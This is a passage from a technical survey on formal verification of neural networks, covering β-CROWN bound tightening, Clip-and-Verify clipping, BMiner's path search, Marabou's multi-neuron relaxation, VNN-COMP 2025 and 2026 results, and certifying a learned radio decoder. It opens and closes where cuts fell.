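On the full box, DeepPoly's upper bound on x8 = x5 − x6 is 2. In the case x4 ≥ 0, x6 equals x4, so the upper expression becomes 0.5·x3 + 1 − x4 = −0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1. This expression reaches 3 at x1 = −1 and x2 = 1, but that point is outside the case because x4 is −2 there.

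β-CROWN corrects this by adding β·x4 to the upper expression, where β ≥ 0. Since x4 ≥ 0 throughout the case, the result is still an upper bound. With β = 0.5, the expression becomes x2 + 1, and the bound returns to 2. For a lower bound, the method subtracts the term. The verifier α,β-CROWN, built mainly at the University of Illinois, combines the β multipliers with optimised lower slopes, which its developers call α.

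### Which bounds a case can reuse

Bounds computed before a split remain valid after it, so a verifier can choose which ones are worth recomputing. Splitting on x3 does not change the expressions for x3 and x4, but it can tighten the bounds in later layers.

Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) write in *Clip-and-Verify* that existing verifiers usually keep the hidden-layer bounds from the first pass and recompute only the output bound. On the MNIST classifier with nine layers of 200 neurons, computing the lower bounds for all hidden neurons takes about 475 million multiplications. Substituting back from one output difference takes 476,800, about a thousandth as many. But the hidden-layer bounds stay as loose as they were at the start, so the search may need more splits.

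Lookahead can also provide reusable bounds. If a neuron's lower bound is 1 in one half of a simulated split and 2 in the other, then 1 is a valid lower bound across both halves, so the neuron is active throughout. Davis and colleagues reuse such bounds in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN, because CROWN's choice of slopes can turn tighter bounds in one layer into looser bounds in the next.

### Clip-and-Verify: shrinking the region

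Clip-and-Verify tightens hidden-layer bounds without repeating the whole backward pass. It uses linear constraints that the verifier has already computed, either from the signs of split neurons or from the output bound.

In the small network, the first pass gave x7 ≤ x1 + 2, so the property x7 < 2.5 can fail only where x1 ≥ 0.5. The first technique, relaxed clipping, cuts the input box down to that part. On the smaller box, x3 and x4 both range over [−0.5, 2], and their upper lines become 0.8·(x3 + 0.5) and 0.8·(x4 + 0.5). This gives x7 ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4, which proves the property without a split. Clip-and-Verify normally clips after a split, so that each half gets its own smaller box.

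DeepSRGR uses the same reasoning but finds the new bounds with linear programs, whereas relaxed clipping uses only a short formula for each input. The verifier then evaluates its stored linear expressions over the smaller box. On a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per case, while repeating the backward pass could take 10 seconds.

The second technique, complete clipping, keeps the constraint instead of enclosing the remaining inputs in a box. It bounds a neuron's expression by choosing the best multiplier β, as in the x8 example. The coefficients there are β − 0.5 and 1.5 − β, which are zero at β = 0.5 and β = 1.5 respectively. With one constraint, an optimal β always lies at zero or at a value where a coefficient is zero, so the program only has to sort these values and find the right one. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier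 at a time. On the same task, the commercial solver Gurobi, even when limited to ten iterations, took over 880 times as long for similar accuracy.

The table shows three benchmarks on which the verifier splits inputs.

| Benchmark | Version | Cases | Time (s) | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of neural controllers | no clipping | 142,293,985 | 115 | 40 |
| | relaxed | 66,412,652 | 98 | 40 |
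| | complete | 5,334,421 | 84 | 40 |
| ACAS Xu | no clipping | 7,154,387 | 281 | 138 |
| | relaxed | 2,557,715 | 150 | 139 |
| | complete | 1,533,068 | 169 | 139 |
| Networks for computer systems | no clipping | 4,440,252 | 1,581 | 194 |
| | relaxed | 2,300,894 | 1,166 | 194 |
| | complete | 2,141,288 | 2,846 | 194 |

Complete clipping always produces the fewest cases, but it is the fastest version only on the first benchmark. On the third, it halves the number of cases but takes 80% longer than no clipping. The times without clipping appear to come from the 2024 verification competition, so case counts are safer for comparing the version without clipping with the others.

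Clipping matters most on very hard problems. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN did not finish proving the stability of a controller for a simulated quadrotor within three days. With relaxed clipping it finished in 58 hours after 2.6 billion cases, and with complete clipping in 22 hours after 1.1 billion.

The gains are smaller on image classifiers, where the verifier splits ReLUs. Adding clipping to β-CROWN raised the number of properties proved from 119 to 126 on a CIFAR-100 benchmark, where at most 168 could be true, and from 135 to 140 on Tiny ImageNet, where at most 157 could be true.

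### Skipping cases along a path

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes BMiner, a verifier that runs the bounding step less often without changing it. BMiner can use DeepPoly or any other approximate verifier to bound each case.

The cases form a tree, with the original problem at the top. Along each path, every split fixes one more ReLU and usually tightens the bound, until the verifier can prove the case. Ordinary branch and bound checks every case along the path. BMiner fixes several ReLUs at once and searches for the first provable case.

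Suppose that case comes after 13 splits. Checking every step takes 13 bounding runs below the top. One version of BMiner uses exponential search and could check depths 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, then 12, 14 and 13, for a total of eight runs. It cannot accept the proof at depth 16 because that proof covers only one of the eight cases created by the last three splits. A second version estimates the depth from how quickly the bound improves. If the bound rises from −6 to −4 over the first four splits, it should reach zero after about 12 splits in total.

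Both versions depend on bounds that rarely get worse after a split. Ren and colleagues measured this in α,β-CROWN on five networks.

| Network | Tree size | Paths on which no split loosens the bound | Splits that do not loosen the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L2 | 163 | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| MNIST, L4 | 2,535 | 72.3% | 96.6% |
| OVAL21, base | 896 | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| OVAL21, deep | 366 | 98.3% | 99.8% |
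| OVAL21, wide | 877 | 98.8% | 99.9% |

Even on the second network, fewer than 4% of splits loosened the bound. The share of clean paths is much lower because one such split near the top affects every path below it.

On 500 MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems, BMiner reduced average verification time by 17% to 30% compared with two current tools, and by up to 44.7%. The saving is smaller than in the 13-split example, probably in part because paths share their upper cases, which ordinary branch and bound checks only once.

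### Marabou and bounds on several neurons

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, combines case splits with a constraint solver and runs on ordinary processors. Before splitting, it tightens its bounds so that fewer ReLUs are unstable. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) describe Marabou's symbolic bound tightening as back-substitution followed by concretization, with symbolic intervals and DeepPoly as two variants.

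Their own method adds linear bounds that involve several neurons at once, such as x5 + x6 ≤ 2 in the small network. This bound proves without any split that x7 stays below 2.5, whereas separate bounds on x5 and x6 give a limit of 3.

PRIMA also uses joint bounds, but computing them for every neuron is slow on large networks. Shmuel and Katz compute them only for a small group of neurons and use adjustable single-neuron bounds elsewhere. They choose the group using the scores that other verifiers use to decide which neuron to split, since a neuron worth splitting probably has a loose relaxation. The new bounds are never looser than the single-neuron bounds, because the method keeps those too.

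On fully connected MNIST networks, Marabou solved 49% more robustness queries with this method than without it, and its running time fell by 17%. The tests compared versions of Marabou, so they do not show how the method would perform in a GPU verifier.

### The verification competition

The annual competition VNN-COMP compares complete tools on computers of equal rental price. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools on 16 main benchmarks. A tool earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each wrong one. The organisers scaled the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100.

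| Place | Verifier | Score | Settled | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples | How it bounds the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 0 | backward linear bounds with optimised slopes |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 5 | an abstraction of the network, inside a logic solver |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 0 | zonotopes |
| 4 | CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 2 | zonotopes |
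| 5 | NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 0 | star sets, which are linear images of polyhedra |
| 6 | nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 0 | star sets and zonotopes, with early support for DeepPoly-style bounds |
| 7 | SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 55 | sampling, without sound bounds |

NNV ranked above nnenum despite settling fewer properties, because every benchmark counts equally. The organisers also scored the results with a tolerance of one millionth for counterexamples, because rounding had made some fail on different hardware. With that tolerance, α,β-CROWN received the full 1,600 points, so no tool beat it on any main benchmark.

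Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best tools seem to be converging on GPU-based linear bounds inside branch and bound. PyRAT, however, finished third on a machine without a GPU. The ranking is weaker evidence for back-substitution itself, because α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes (extra constraints on groups of neurons) and, for small networks, integer programming.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists 13 tools. α,β-CROWN won again, followed by Vibecheck (Stony Brook University), PyRAT and NeuralSAT. The first eight tools, including PyRAT, all ran on machines with a GPU.

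### A learned communication system

Some applications still work without a search over cases. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* examines a system in which one network encodes an image for radio transmission and another reconstructs it. The goal is to bound the reconstruction error when the radio channel distorts the signal. The tests use CIFAR-10 images, so the decoder produces 3,072 colour values. The verifier back-substitutes through the decoder with optimised slopes.

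Two changes made the bounds useful. One handles a rotation that the channel applies to every transmitted symbol. If the verifier gives each symbol its own interval, it lets the symbols rotate by different amounts, which is the dependency problem again. The researchers therefore added a linear layer in front of the decoder that takes the cosine and sine of the rotation angle as inputs. For angles of up to 10 degrees in either direction, these range over about [0.985, 1] and [−0.174, 0.174]. Back-substitution can then account for all symbols sharing the same rotation. This lowered the median error bound on the large decoder from 0.46 to 0.27.

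The other change was to train the decoder to react less strongly to small input changes. With this training, the limit on how fast its output can change fell from 215.6 to 25.5. The bound on the average pixel error fell to 0.08 from above 1, which is useless for pixel values between 0 and 1.

With both changes, the verifier certified 192 cases at a 10-degree rotation error, compared with 19 when it used the new training but separate intervals. In tests with real radios, the largest observed error was 0.082 and the certified limit was 0.128. The limit was therefore at most about 1.6 times the true worst case, provided the observed distortions stayed within the certified range.
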